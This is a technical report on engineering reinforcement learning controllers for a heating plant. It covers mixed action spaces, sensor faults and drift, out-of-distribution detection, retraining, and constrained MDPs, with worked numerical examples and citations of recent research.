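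In the action from the first section, boiler 1 is on at 72 °C and boiler 2 is off. Suppose the policy gives this switch pattern a probability of 0.8 and draws boiler 1's setpoint from a Gaussian with a mean of 70 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. The density at 72 °C is 0.088 per degree, so the log-probability is −0.22 − 2.43 = −2.65. Boiler 2's setpoint has no effect while the boiler is off, so the sum should leave it out. If the software includes it anyway, every update also pushes that setpoint in a direction unrelated to the outcome.

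Even with this simple sum, an engineer still has to choose whether to apply PPO's limit to the action as a whole or to each part separately. PyTorch documents a setting that switches between a summed log-probability and separate ones. According to TorchRL's release notes, as copied by Safety CLI, the library is moving towards separate values and its interaction with PPO has changed. An engineer who upgrades TorchRL midway through a project should therefore check that a mixed policy still trains as before.

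Gym's interface can describe mixed actions, which is a fair reply to Kuhnle and colleagues' criticism of it. The obstacles for DQN and SAC come from the algorithms. For PPO, the obstacle is Stable-Baselines3's code, which accepts switches and continuous settings separately but not together, even though the mathematics of combining them requires only an addition. GPUOpen's *schola.sb3.action_space_patch.HybridDistribution* documents an add-on from the chip maker AMD that patches a mixed distribution into Stable-Baselines3. A smaller library, documented on another page titled *RL Algorithms*, lists support for composite spaces under PPO, SAC and DQN, although its DQN still needs discrete parts.

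Benchmark tasks are probably part of the reason for libraries' limited support for mixed actions. Flavin and Sen (2026) observe in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* that frameworks such as Gymnasium support complex actions, but their default environments mostly use a single action type. Library authors who test on those environments have little reason to support actions that combine types.

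### Turning every setting into a list

The easiest way to make mixed actions work with a reinforcement learning library is to make the continuous settings discrete, as the designers of the ETA factory's controller did. If each boiler is either off or on at one of 11 setpoints, spaced 2.5 °C apart, it has 12 options. Two boilers have $12^2 = 144$ joint actions, which DQN can handle easily, but six have $12^6 = 2{,}985{,}984$. If the last hidden layer had 256 units, the output layer alone would then contain about 764 million weights, and most of the joint actions would never occur in training.

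Finer temperature steps make the number of joint actions grow even faster as boilers are added. Halving the spacing to 1.25 °C gives 22 options per boiler, which means 484 joint actions for two boilers and 113 million for six. Spacing of 2.5 °C seems fine for a large storage tank, so I would not expect a discrete list to make control of two boilers much worse. Equipment that needs precise settings, or a site with many units, needs a better method.

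Coarse steps can also make learning more reliable. *Continuous + discrete action space and custom model*, a post on Ray's forum, describes a PPO policy that learned when it chose amounts in steps of 10 per cent but stopped learning when the amount became continuous. The user suspected a mistake in the code, so the post is weak evidence about mixed actions in general, but a discrete version takes little effort and is worth getting to work first.

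### Ways to split an action into parts

A policy can avoid the long list by choosing each part of the action separately. Six boilers with 12 options each then need only 72 outputs. The simplest design gives one network several output branches, or heads. For example, in the PPO policy documented by OpenDILab, a shared encoder processes the observation, a discrete head chooses the type of action, and a continuous head chooses its settings.

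If the heads choose independently, they cannot coordinate their random choices. On a mild day, the plant might need exactly one of its two boilers, and either would do. A policy that has not yet settled on one would run each boiler half the time. Both would then run on a quarter of the steps and neither on another quarter, so half its decisions would be wrong. The heads can eventually learn a fixed choice, such as always using boiler 1, but until then each receives misleading feedback about the other.

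Value decomposition splits the critic's estimate in a similar way:

$$Q(s, a) = V(s) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h(s, a_h),$$

where $A_h$ is the advantage of head *h*, the amount its choice adds to the value of the state. The maximum is now easy to find, because the best joint action consists of the best choice for each head. The price is that a sum cannot express how one choice affects the merit of another. Suppose the four switch patterns have these values on the mild day, and the critic fits a sum to them by least squares:

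| Boilers running | True value | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −2.5 |
| Boiler 1 only | 0 | −1.5 |
| Boiler 2 only | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both | −2 | −0.5 |

The critic estimates that each boiler is useful on average, so it rates running both highest. That estimate falls as the policy runs both more often, but no additive estimate can match all four values at once. QPLEX, a more flexible version, combines the advantages through another network. Flavin and Sen's adaptation requires that a higher advantage for one head never lowers the total. This keeps the maximum easy to find, but the adaptation still can't represent this example, because starting boiler 1 helps when boiler 2 is off and hurts when it is on.

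An autoregressive policy makes its choices in order, and each head receives the earlier ones as input:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_h(a_h \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{h-1}).$$

Boiler 1's head might choose "on" half the time, and boiler 2's head then always chooses the opposite. This design can represent any dependence between the parts of an action, but it has to compute them one after another, and someone must choose the order. The heating plant has ample time for the extra computation.

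Parameterised actions suit equipment where each discrete option has its own settings. The benchmark game Platform, for example, offers run, hop and leap, each with a strength, and ignores the strengths of the two moves not chosen. A method called P-DQN trains one network to propose the best settings $c_d(s)$ for every option *d*, and another to score the results. Q-learning's impossible maximum then becomes a short comparison:

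$$\max_{d,\,c}\, Q(s, d, c) \approx \max_d\, Q\big(s, d, c_d(s)\big).$$

The approximation is only as good as the proposed settings, which can get stuck at a local optimum. If the scoring network receives all the proposed settings together, a change in boiler 2's setpoint can also alter the score of an option in which boiler 2 is off. The number of options still doubles with each added boiler, from four with two boilers to 64 with six.

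### A comparison of 220 configurations

Until recently, researchers mostly tested these designs one or two at a time, each on its own tasks. In June 2026, Flavin and Sen compared independent networks, shared encoders, two kinds of value decomposition, autoregressive heads and joint lists within the PPO, SAC and DQN algorithm families. They ran each on discrete, continuous and mixed versions of four small tasks, including Platform and a lunar lander. They trained each of the 220 configurations five times, for a total of 1,100 runs.

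How the policy divided the action generally mattered more than whether its parts were discrete, continuous or mixed. Joint lists did worse in all three families, although most contained only 300 to 6,000 actions, far fewer than the three million for six boilers. Autoregressive heads did best with SAC and DQN, but with PPO they did worse than a shared encoder with a decomposed critic, so the paper's praise for them "across the board" is too strong. Flavin and Sen suspect that, with PPO, feeding randomly drawn settings from one head to the next added more noise than information.

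A separate experiment shows why the decomposed critic helped PPO. At each step, only one of two heads could earn or lose a large reward, and the observation indicated which. An ordinary critic assigns one value to the whole action, so the idle head received credit and blame for the other's choices. PPO with that critic averaged 6.7, while versions with decomposed critics scored between 82 and 89. A policy for two boilers has the same problem whenever one is off and the other has a poor setpoint. The task was built to expose this fault, so the gap on a real plant would probably be smaller.

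SAC was the exception to the finding about action types, doing very well when every action was continuous and poorly when every action was discrete. SAC rewards a policy for staying random, measured by its entropy, and adjusts the size of that reward to hit a target entropy. The entropy of a single switch cannot exceed 0.69, while that of a continuous setting has no upper limit and can be negative. Flavin and Sen found that with one shared target, one part of the policy became fixed while the other became highly random, so they gave each part its own target. In a shooting task with 300 discrete choices, a target that worked elsewhere still made the entropy reward outweigh the reward for hitting anything. Boiler switching could have the same problem, since a good policy should be quite predictable about when it starts a burner.

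Flavin and Sen recommend a shared encoder with value decomposition as the default, and autoregressive heads where the extra computing time is acceptable. They advise against the QPLEX variants for large action spaces. This advice is sensible for a first attempt, but their tasks were games and simple physics problems, and most versions had no more than four controlled parts. Training took between 200,000 and three million steps, so a plant engineer would need to repeat the comparison in a simulator of the site.

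### When the set of actions changes

A Gymnasium environment normally has a fixed action space, but the actions available in a real plant change when a boiler is out for maintenance or the owner installs another. If boiler 2 is out of service, only 12 of the 144 joint actions remain. The usual remedy is masking, which gives unavailable actions a probability of zero. Masking can also enforce some operating limits.

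Masking the policy's choice is not enough for Q-learning. The target must also use only the actions available at the next step, $\mathcal{A}(s')$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} Q(s', a').$$

If the maximum still runs over all 144 actions, the critic's value estimates include heat from a boiler that cannot start, and the error spreads back to earlier states. The software therefore has to store the list of available actions with each piece of experience.

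A new boiler is a harder case, because the network has no output for it. LIFT's positional scheme avoids this problem for database fields. A more general approach is to give the critic a description of each candidate action, such as the boiler's maximum heat output, its efficiency and the proposed setpoint. The critic scores the candidates one by one, so their number can vary. It can score a boiler that wasn't in its training data, but the score is only trustworthy if the training boilers were similar.

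In 2023, the developers of Pearl, an open-source library from Meta, listed changing action sets among the practical needs that existing open-source libraries did not explicitly address. Support has improved since then but is still partial. Under DQN, Ray's documentation refers users with variable-length action spaces to a masking example that uses PPO, a different algorithm. Stable-Baselines3 lists a maskable version of PPO that accepts discrete choices and switches but not continuous settings. This version could stop a policy from starting boiler 2, but it could not keep a continuous setpoint below 70 °C while a pump is under repair.

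An engineer who expects a two-boiler plant to grow can reserve outputs for six boilers and mask the four that do not exist yet. But if the simulator never includes a third boiler, training leaves the weights for its outputs at their random starting values, and the policy's first decisions for that boiler will be close to arbitrary.

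## Inputs that are missing, drift or change

A third boiler would also bring new readings, and the policy network has nowhere to put them. On the heating plant, the network takes six numbers: the three tank temperatures, the heat the building is drawing, and whether each boiler is running. Training code commonly rescales each number $x_i$ first, using the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the training data. This step is normalisation. The first layer then multiplies the results by its weights and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$:

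$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad h = \phi(Wz + b).$$

If the layer has 64 units, the matrix $W$ has 64 rows and six columns, one column per input. Training fits each column to one sensor, in one position and one unit, on a plant that behaves in a certain way. Four kinds of problem can spoil that fit:

| Problem | Example | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Hot water may end just below the middle thermometer or just above the bottom one | Identical inputs, so identical decisions |
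| Faulty or missing reading | The top thermometer sticks at 64 °C | The boiler keeps running because the tank never seems to warm |
| Slow change in the plant or its load | Limescale reduces a boiler's output | Commands still suit the clean boiler |
| Changed list of sensors or equipment | The owner adds a fourth thermometer | Seven inputs do not fit six columns |

These problems are hard to tell apart. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a controller usually has no measurement of wear, buildup in pipes or the condition of its own sensors. Their effects may look like noise, gradual change or randomness.

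### What three thermometers leave out

Suppose the tank holds 6,000 litres, with thermometers at 10, 50 and 90 per cent of its height. The top and middle read 70 °C and the bottom reads 45 °C. The boundary between hot and cool water could be anywhere between the lower two thermometers, which have 2,400 litres between them. The two extremes differ by about 70 kWh of stored heat, enough to supply a building with 35 kW for two hours. A policy can't distinguish the two cases from these readings alone, however much it is trained.

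Earlier readings help. If the middle thermometer reached 70 °C only a few minutes ago, while the boilers were filling the tank with hot water from the top, the boundary must still be close to it. Control engineers usually turn such evidence into a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the plant. Vernade and colleagues give the update rule, which in this report's notation is

$$p(s_t \mid o_0,\dots,o_t) \propto p(o_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_t \mid o_0,\dots,o_{t-1}).$$

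The last factor is a forecast from a model of the plant, and the other measures how well each possible state explains the new readings. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the rule becomes the Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering. When a reading is missing, the filter simply skips the correction and keeps the forecast, and its estimate becomes less certain. But it needs a reasonable model of the plant.

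Reinforcement learning researchers more often give the policy its recent history directly. The simplest way is to stack past observations into one long input. *Pearl* (Zhu, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2023) includes example code for Meta's library that triples the input size to hold three observations. Two hours of readings on the heating plant would need 40 steps of six values each, or 240 inputs. A recurrent network, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), avoids this growth in input size.

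Zhu and colleagues compared Pearl with six other libraries and found that only RLlib and Pearl offered a way to summarise history. Ready-made recurrent policies are easier to find now. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a recurrent version of PPO from Stable-Baselines3's companion library, so that the policy can infer a building's hidden thermal behaviour from the building's past responses.

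Memory does not solve everything. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) argues that memory-based designs never explicitly show the policy how stored heat will make temperatures drift later. Its method predicts that drift and gives the prediction to the policy. The general problem of acting on partial observations is also intractable in theory, although Vernade and colleagues note that history-based methods often work well in practice.

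### A Fahrenheit reading in a Celsius network

Suppose the top thermometer's training readings had a mean of 65 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. Nearly all of them lay between 55 and 75 °C, so the network received values between −2 and 2. A technician then replaces the thermometer with one that reports Fahrenheit. Water at 65 °C now arrives as 149, and the network receives

$$\frac{149 - 65}{5} = 16.8$$

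where it should receive 0.

Suppose the network amounts to a simple rule: the log-odds of running boiler 1 are $0.4 - 1.1z$, where *z* is the normalised temperature at the top. With the old thermometer, water at 65 °C gives log-odds of 0.4, so the boiler runs with a probability of 60 per cent. With the new one, the log-odds at the same temperature are −18.1, and the probability is about one in 70 million. When the tank has cooled to 50 °C, the reading is 122 and the probability is still only one in 190,000. It reaches 50 per cent when the reading falls to 66.8, which means the water is at 19 °C. A real network is more complex, but it can fail in the same way.

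The network gives no warning because it returns an output for any set of numbers and keeps no record of which inputs occurred in training. Its output probabilities weigh the actions against each other but don't indicate whether the input was familiar. Here the policy looks far more certain with the wrong thermometer than it ever did with the right one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) warns that an unobserved shift of this kind can silently degrade a controller's performance.

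Some software keeps updating the mean and standard deviation during operation. This would eventually repair the Fahrenheit fault, since 149 would become the new average, but it would also hide real problems. If the tank stayed at 50 °C for weeks, the policy's input would settle at zero and no longer show that the water was cold. It is safer to freeze the training statistics or, as Ali and colleagues do for their hotel valves, to scale every input by a fixed physical range. Clipping adds some protection but does not correct a wrong reading. With a ceiling of 100 °C, the input drops from 16.8 to 7, and the boiler still stays off.

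### Missing and stuck readings

The effect of a missing reading depends on what the software substitutes for it. If it substitutes zero, the network receives −13, which corresponds to an impossibly cold tank, and the rule above almost certainly lights the boiler even if the water is at 84 °C. If it passes on NaN ("not a number"), the NaN normally spreads to every unit in the layer and then to the action. Comparisons with NaN are also false, so code that stops the boiler when the reading exceeds 85 °C would never take effect.

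Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated sensors that froze at their last value and sensors that dropped out, varying how often each fault occurred and how long it lasted. Both faults considerably reduced the final performance of two strong algorithms, even though the algorithms trained with the faults present.

Memory can reduce the effect of missing inputs. In a task for several cooperating learners, *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) replaced one learner's audio input with zeros on half of all steps. The success rate of a model with a recurrent memory fell from 91.4 to 85.2 per cent, while a version that simply joined the sensor streams succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time. The memory retained the target's likely position until the sound returned.

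On a plant, a lost sensor signal may not return for days. If a sensor drops half its readings at random, the chance that ten given readings in a row are all missing is about one in a thousand, but a broken cable causes 480 missing readings a day. *MEMBOT* (2025) reports that LSTM policies have outperformed both memoryless policies and classical filters when sensors drop out, but also that most earlier work did not model outages that persist over time. Success with random gaps is therefore weak evidence that a policy can work for a weekend without its top thermometer.

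The training data also need to contain gaps. *RoboDreamer* (2026) finds that changing the type of network does not by itself teach a walking robot to deal with missing observations. Its method hides parts of the input during training and makes the network reconstruct the missing physical quantities. An engineer could similarly blank one thermometer for days at a time in the heating plant's simulator and add an input that marks it as absent. The policy would probably become more cautious, and a little more expensive to run when every sensor works.

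### Checking the inputs

Ordinary code can catch many faults before they reach the network. A range check rejects a reading of 149 °C in a water tank. A rate check rejects a jump of 84 degrees in three minutes, since the tank normally changes by 0.4 degrees in that time. Another check can flag a thermometer whose reading has not changed for an hour while a boiler was running. Comparing sensors catches some errors that pass the range check. If a thermometer near the bottom of the tank reports in Fahrenheit, water at 25 °C arrives as 77, which is within range, but the bottom should not be hotter than the top.

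Ali and colleagues put five such barriers in front of their temperature forecaster, a model that predicts each unit's next reading and learns from every five-minute cycle. One barrier replaces a missing value with that unit's usual value for the time of day, based on about three days of history. Another clips temperatures to a physical range, and a third limits how much the model's weights can change in one cycle. After three recorded spikes of 3 to 5 °C, the forecasts settled within nine cycles, or 45 minutes. A wrong value inside the permitted range still affects one update of the model. Filling gaps is also risky, because if the cooling fails while readings are missing, the normal-looking substitutes can hide the failure.

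Someone may also falsify readings. Vernade and colleagues list reliable performance under adversarial disturbances among the field's open problems. Checks designed to catch accidental faults offer little protection, since an attacker who knows the limits can send a steady, plausible reading of 64 °C.

Out-of-distribution detection is a more general kind of check. A detector learns what normal operation looks like and gives each new moment a score for strangeness. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated lunar lander. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty moment above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Some of the best results were:

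| Fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sensor dropout | 0.998 |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift in the dynamics | 0.869 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 |
| Changed response to one action only | 0.636 |

The faults that are easy to detect produce readings that look wrong individually. Delayed readings look normal individually, so a detector has to detect that they don't follow from the latest commands. The scores also overstate how well any one detector performs across the faults, because the table shows only the best detector's score for each fault. No single detector averaged more than 0.874.

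In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.958, learns to predict each state from the one before it and from the one after it. A forward-only version did about as well and raised the alarm sooner, so they recommend that simpler version.

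Even the top detector, which scored 0.958, flagged 12.8 per cent of normal moments when its threshold was set to catch 95 per cent of faulty ones. At that rate, the heating plant would get 61 false alarms in its 480 daily decisions, and its operators would soon ignore them. Averaging the score over 20 steps improved accuracy noticeably, but 20 steps take an hour on this plant, a delay that is tolerable for a storage tank but usually not for a robot.

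Mittag and colleagues also found that scores can rise during an episode with no fault present. In their earlier tests, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when they compared faulty and normal runs at the same time step. A plant engineer who compares January's readings with October's could likewise mistake a change over time for a fault.

### New sensors and rearranged ones

Adding a sensor normally stops the program with an error because the input no longer matches the network's input size. This is inconvenient but safe. Reordering the existing sensors is worse, since the number of inputs stays the same and the program raises no error. *Invariant Control Strategies for Active Flow Control using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tested this by shuffling the sensor inputs of two trained policies that controlled a simulated fluid flow. The ordinary network then produced only its maximum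 output, while the graph network, which processes sensors as connected points without a fixed order, behaved exactly as before.

The basic idea is to apply one small network $f$ to every sensor and then average the results:

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i, p_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the reading and $p_i$ describes the sensor, for example its height and type. The number of sensors $n$ can then change without altering any weights. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) uses a more flexible version, in which the network learns how much weight to give each sensor from its position and its neighbours.

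A network that accepts any number of sensors can still make poor decisions. If a tank's thermometers read 70, 62 and 45 °C from top to bottom, the plain average is 59 °C. Adding a second thermometer at the top raises the average to 61.75 °C, although the water has not changed. The network can learn to correct for this only if its training includes many sensor layouts. It also depends on correct labels, so swapping the recorded positions of the top and bottom thermometers would still distort its decisions.

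To represent whole machines, Ali and colleagues use a learned row of eight numbers for each unit. One forecaster serves every unit in a group, and a new unit starts with the group's average row. Their valve policy was never trained on one type of fan-coil unit, and in shadow operation its proposals for those units jumped between extremes. The hotel's historical data had also shown the fans as always on, whereas in live data they were off in 23 per cent of cycles. A shared network can thus accept new equipment without being able to control it well.

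### When the plant itself changes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes sensory shifts, which change the observations, from semantic shifts, which change how the system responds. A thermometer that reports Fahrenheit when the policy expects another unit causes a sensory shift. Limescale causes a semantic shift, because the policy's commands no longer have the same effect, even though every reading can still be correct.

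Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed the friction, lengths and masses of simulated robots after training, and in many cases the trained policy failed completely. Training on a range of values can help, though wider ranges slowed learning. The controller can also adapt during operation. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate this by combining reinforcement learning with adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own gains as the plant changes.

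The researchers used Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner from the delay experiments. They trained a policy with SAC for a million steps, then fixed its weights and let it control the robot. After another 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might do. The policy's performance dropped sharply because it applied the same torques to joints that now moved more freely.

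The running motion itself was still suitable. They therefore had another SAC policy output target joint angles and let a simple controller underneath calculate the torques. One of that controller's gains, $k_{\dot\theta}$, multiplies the joint's angular velocity, so it can add to the joint's own damping or cancel part of it. The total damping is approximately

$$d = 2\zeta\omega - k_{\dot\theta},$$

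where $\zeta$ is the joint's damping coefficient and $\omega$ is its natural frequency. The gain starts at zero. Halving $\zeta$ removes $\zeta\omega$ from $d$, and setting $k_{\dot\theta} = -\zeta\omega$, with the original $\zeta$, puts it back. The controller can thus supply the damping that the joint has lost.

The controller has to find this value without information about what changed. Vernade and colleagues recorded 200,000 steps of normal operation and fitted a linear model of how the joints should respond. The controller then compared each movement with the model's prediction and adjusted $k_{\dot\theta}$ to reduce the difference. After the change, the two-level design did only slightly better than plain SAC if its gains stayed fixed. Adaptation made the joints respond much as before, so the old policy worked effectively again.

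This result covers one kind of change in one simulated robot. Impacts with the ground made the usual tracking error useless, so the method used the error of a one-step prediction instead. That change lost the theoretical guarantees that adaptive control offers for linear systems, which are a large part of its appeal to engineers.

The division of labour suits the heating plant. If limescale makes a boiler respond more weakly, an adaptive loop on the PLC can adjust the burner until the water reaches the setpoint again, as long as the burner has power to spare. The loop cannot fix an outdated plan, for instance when new tenants move the main demand from evening to morning. It also cannot correct a faulty thermometer, because it would adjust the burner until the false reading matched the setpoint.

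A controller that keeps learning can change its plan, but it is just as vulnerable to bad measurements. In the home heating and cooling trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learned controller used the temperature of the air returning to the equipment, while the thermostat used its own coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the equipment early, so the controller learned from a biased record of its commands' effects.

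### Retraining and redeployment

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that PID controllers tuned by standard rules also need frequent retuning when the plant changes. But a retuned PID controller has only three gains, so it is much easier to check than a retrained network.

A retrained policy can lose old skills while it gains new ones. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the stability-plasticity dilemma in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. A heating policy that updates only on July's data may handle frost poorly in November. The common remedy is to mix old experience with new. Ali and colleagues do this in their nightly training and also penalise the candidate policy for differing greatly from the one in service. Their system then scores the candidate on days left out of its training data, and operators can restore the previous version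 by copying a file.

Updating the weights is not enough when the decision problem has changed. Gazi and colleagues review systems that interact with people, using as their main case HeartSteps, an app that suggests when to take a walk. Over four deployments, its developers removed suggestions that didn't work, redefined the reward, added sensors and recruited different groups of people. These changes each altered part of the decision problem, so the team analysed old data and redesigned the algorithm between deployments.

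The first HeartSteps deployment sent suggestions at random, with a fixed probability of 60 per cent, to measure their effect, and used no learning algorithm. The second deployment used those data to choose its inputs, set its starting assumptions and build a simulator. It kept some randomness in every decision so that its records would be useful later. A plant can tolerate less random experimentation than a walking app, but small variations in a setpoint, well inside the operating limits, would serve the same purpose.

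This suggests installing the fourth thermometer and recording its readings for a heating season before any policy uses them. The engineer can then add the thermometer to the simulator, retrain the policy with seven inputs and run the new version in shadow mode. Meanwhile, the old policy can keep running on its original six inputs, provided nobody removes or rewires their sensors.

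## Operating limits, rewards and wear

A basic Markov decision process can discourage overheating only by lowering the reward, so the engineer has to decide how much to subtract when the tank goes over its 85 °C limit. A fourth thermometer would show more precisely how close the tank is to that limit, but it wouldn't keep the water below it.

### A penalty works as a price

Suppose the top of the tank is at 84.8 °C early one morning because boiler 1's burner has overshot its setpoint. The policy can stop the boiler and restart it later, which wastes 0.30 of gas on reheating it. If the policy leaves the boiler running, the tank will be above the 85 °C limit for two steps before the morning demand cools it, and the reward deducts a fixed penalty for each of those steps.

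| Penalty per step | Stop and restart | Keep running | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 | Keep running |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 | Stop |

The preferred action reverses at a penalty of 0.15. Even a penalty of 0.20 does not act as a limit, because the policy still gains by overheating the tank whenever that saves more than 0.20 per step. For example, if stopping meant restarting both boilers, with a loss of 0.60 in reward, the policy would again do better to keep them running.

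A huge penalty causes other problems. At 1,000 per step, one violation lowers the reward as much as five days of gas use. A policy that overheats the tank by accident early in training may then learn to keep it lukewarm, which defeats the purpose of having storage. The critic's estimates also have to be accurate to a few cents when the values are in the thousands.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) measured how the size of a penalty affects learning. They trained a program with PPO to harvest resources in a small strategy game and deducted points for invalid commands. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 led to an average score of 40, and a penalty of 0.1 to one of 30. With a penalty of 1, the program stopped giving invalid commands but also harvested nothing.

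Real plants have several conflicting goals. Lademann and colleagues list five for the ETA factory: operating cost, reliable supply, energy efficiency, wear and carbon emissions. The controller's reward adds up the monetary costs and subtracts weighted terms for temperature deviations, switch-ons and short running times. The designers used the existing rule-based controller as a reference for the weights, which is a sensible start because the operators already accept its compromises. But the weights still allow the new controller to accept a violation if the gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

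### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. It adds a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ and a budget $d$ to the ordinary process. On the heating plant, the cost could be 1 for every step above 85 °C and 0 otherwise. With $J_r$ for the expected discounted sum of rewards and $J_c$ for that of costs, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

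The operator now chooses a budget, which has a physical meaning, and the algorithm has to find the penalty. Lagrangian methods do this with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a policy within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the lowest value of $L$ over all multipliers is $J_r$, at $\lambda = 0$. For a policy over the budget, the bracket is positive, and $L$ falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. The policy with the highest such minimum is therefore the best one within the budget:

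$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda).$$

Algorithms approach this solution by alternating two steps. The first holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy. Since $\lambda d$ is then a constant, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The second step holds the policy fixed and moves $\lambda$ downhill on $L$. The slope is $\partial L/\partial\lambda = -(J_c - d)$, so with a step size $\alpha$ the update is

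$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier that sets the penalty rises while the policy exceeds its constraint limit and falls while the policy is below it. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this multiplier as a learned penalty for violations.

Suppose the operator allows violations on 1 per cent of steps, or 4.8 a day, and counts them without discounting. Training starts with $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, and the policy averages 14.8 violations a day, 10 above the limit. The multiplier rises by $0.01 \times 10$ to 0.20, which makes stopping the boiler the better choice in the example above. If violations then fall to 0.8 a day, the next two updates lower the multiplier to 0.16 and then to 0.12, which is below 0.15, so the policy goes back to overheating the tank.

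The Lagrange multiplier adds up past errors, like the integral term of a PID loop, so it tends to overshoot. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the multiplier's late response causes a cycle of violations and excessive caution, and adds a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation at once. Another remedy gives the multiplier a full PID update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller that estimates disturbances and includes the plain and PID updates as special cases.

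### A limit on the average is not a limit at every moment

A budget of 1 per cent permits about 88 hours of violation a year. These could be spread out at about a quarter of an hour each day or come in one stretch of more than three and a half days. The average is the same, but the single stretch could ruin the tank. If every step in violation has a cost of 1, 86 °C also counts the same as 100 °C.

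Discounting weakens the constraint further. If the policy fills the tank at 3:00 and the building draws less heat than expected, the water may pass 85 °C at 9:00, 120 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that violation has only 30 per cent of its full weight when the algorithm evaluates the decision that caused it.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, separate several kinds of constraint, which permit very different things on the heating plant:

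| Constraint | Requirement | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Above 85 °C on at most 1% of steps | 88 hours a year, possibly in one stretch |
| Chance | At least a 99% probability of a day with no violation | Three or four bad days a year, each with violations of any length |
| State-wise (instantaneous) | At or below 85 °C at every step | No violation |

A chance constraint means little without its time span. If the tank has a 99 per cent chance of staying below the limit at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of a day of 480 steps without a violation is $0.99^{480}$, or 0.8 per cent.

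Su and colleagues report that most limits in power systems must hold at every instant, although some voltage and line limits can be exceeded briefly. They note that penalties and Lagrangian methods make a policy more likely to meet constraints but cannot guarantee that it will. The methods that they say do provide guarantees, such as shielding and safety layers, change the action before it reaches the plant. These guarantees can still fail if the real system differs from the model.

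A state-wise limit is hard to enforce because the controller has to act before the tank reaches it. Stopping the burner at 84.9 °C may be too late, since the boiler still holds hot water. A single multiplier is also a poor fit because it gives the limit the same weight in every state. Some methods train a second network to output a multiplier for each state, but this tends to make the oscillation worse.

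If the operator sets the budget $d$ to zero, the multiplier can never fall, because costs are never negative and so neither is $J_c - d$. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A low value permits unsafe behaviour, and a high one can leave the policy permanently overcautious.

### How often trained policies still break limits

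In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They called a policy safe if its average cost stayed below 25 per episode. Where each violating step adds 1 to the cost and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a safe policy can still violate the limits up to 2.5 per cent of the time, which on the heating plant would be 36 minutes a day.

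PPO met this standard in three of the 24 versions without any constraint, in 12 with a fixed penalty, and in 23 with a Lagrangian multiplier. Learning the penalty clearly works better than fixing it in advance, at least for a limit on the average. But PPO with the multiplier earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two versions. Another method, P3O, did so in eight and stayed within the budget in 17.

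Wagner and colleagues applied a much stricter test, in which a single violating step makes the whole episode unsafe. They trained their own algorithm and ten existing ones, which had a cost limit of zero, for 20 million steps in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. On the easier tasks, several algorithms completed at least 99 per cent of episodes safely. On the two tasks where a robot drives to a goal through many hazards, one algorithm had the best safety rates, 88 and 89 per cent, but its average reward was negative, so it mostly failed at the task. Wagner and colleagues' algorithm requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve reward. It earned positive reward on both tasks, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy goes into service.

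Loosening the limit to 15 made the existing algorithms less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. Tightening a limit can reduce reward substantially. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit in their Lagrangian method, lowering it from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained.

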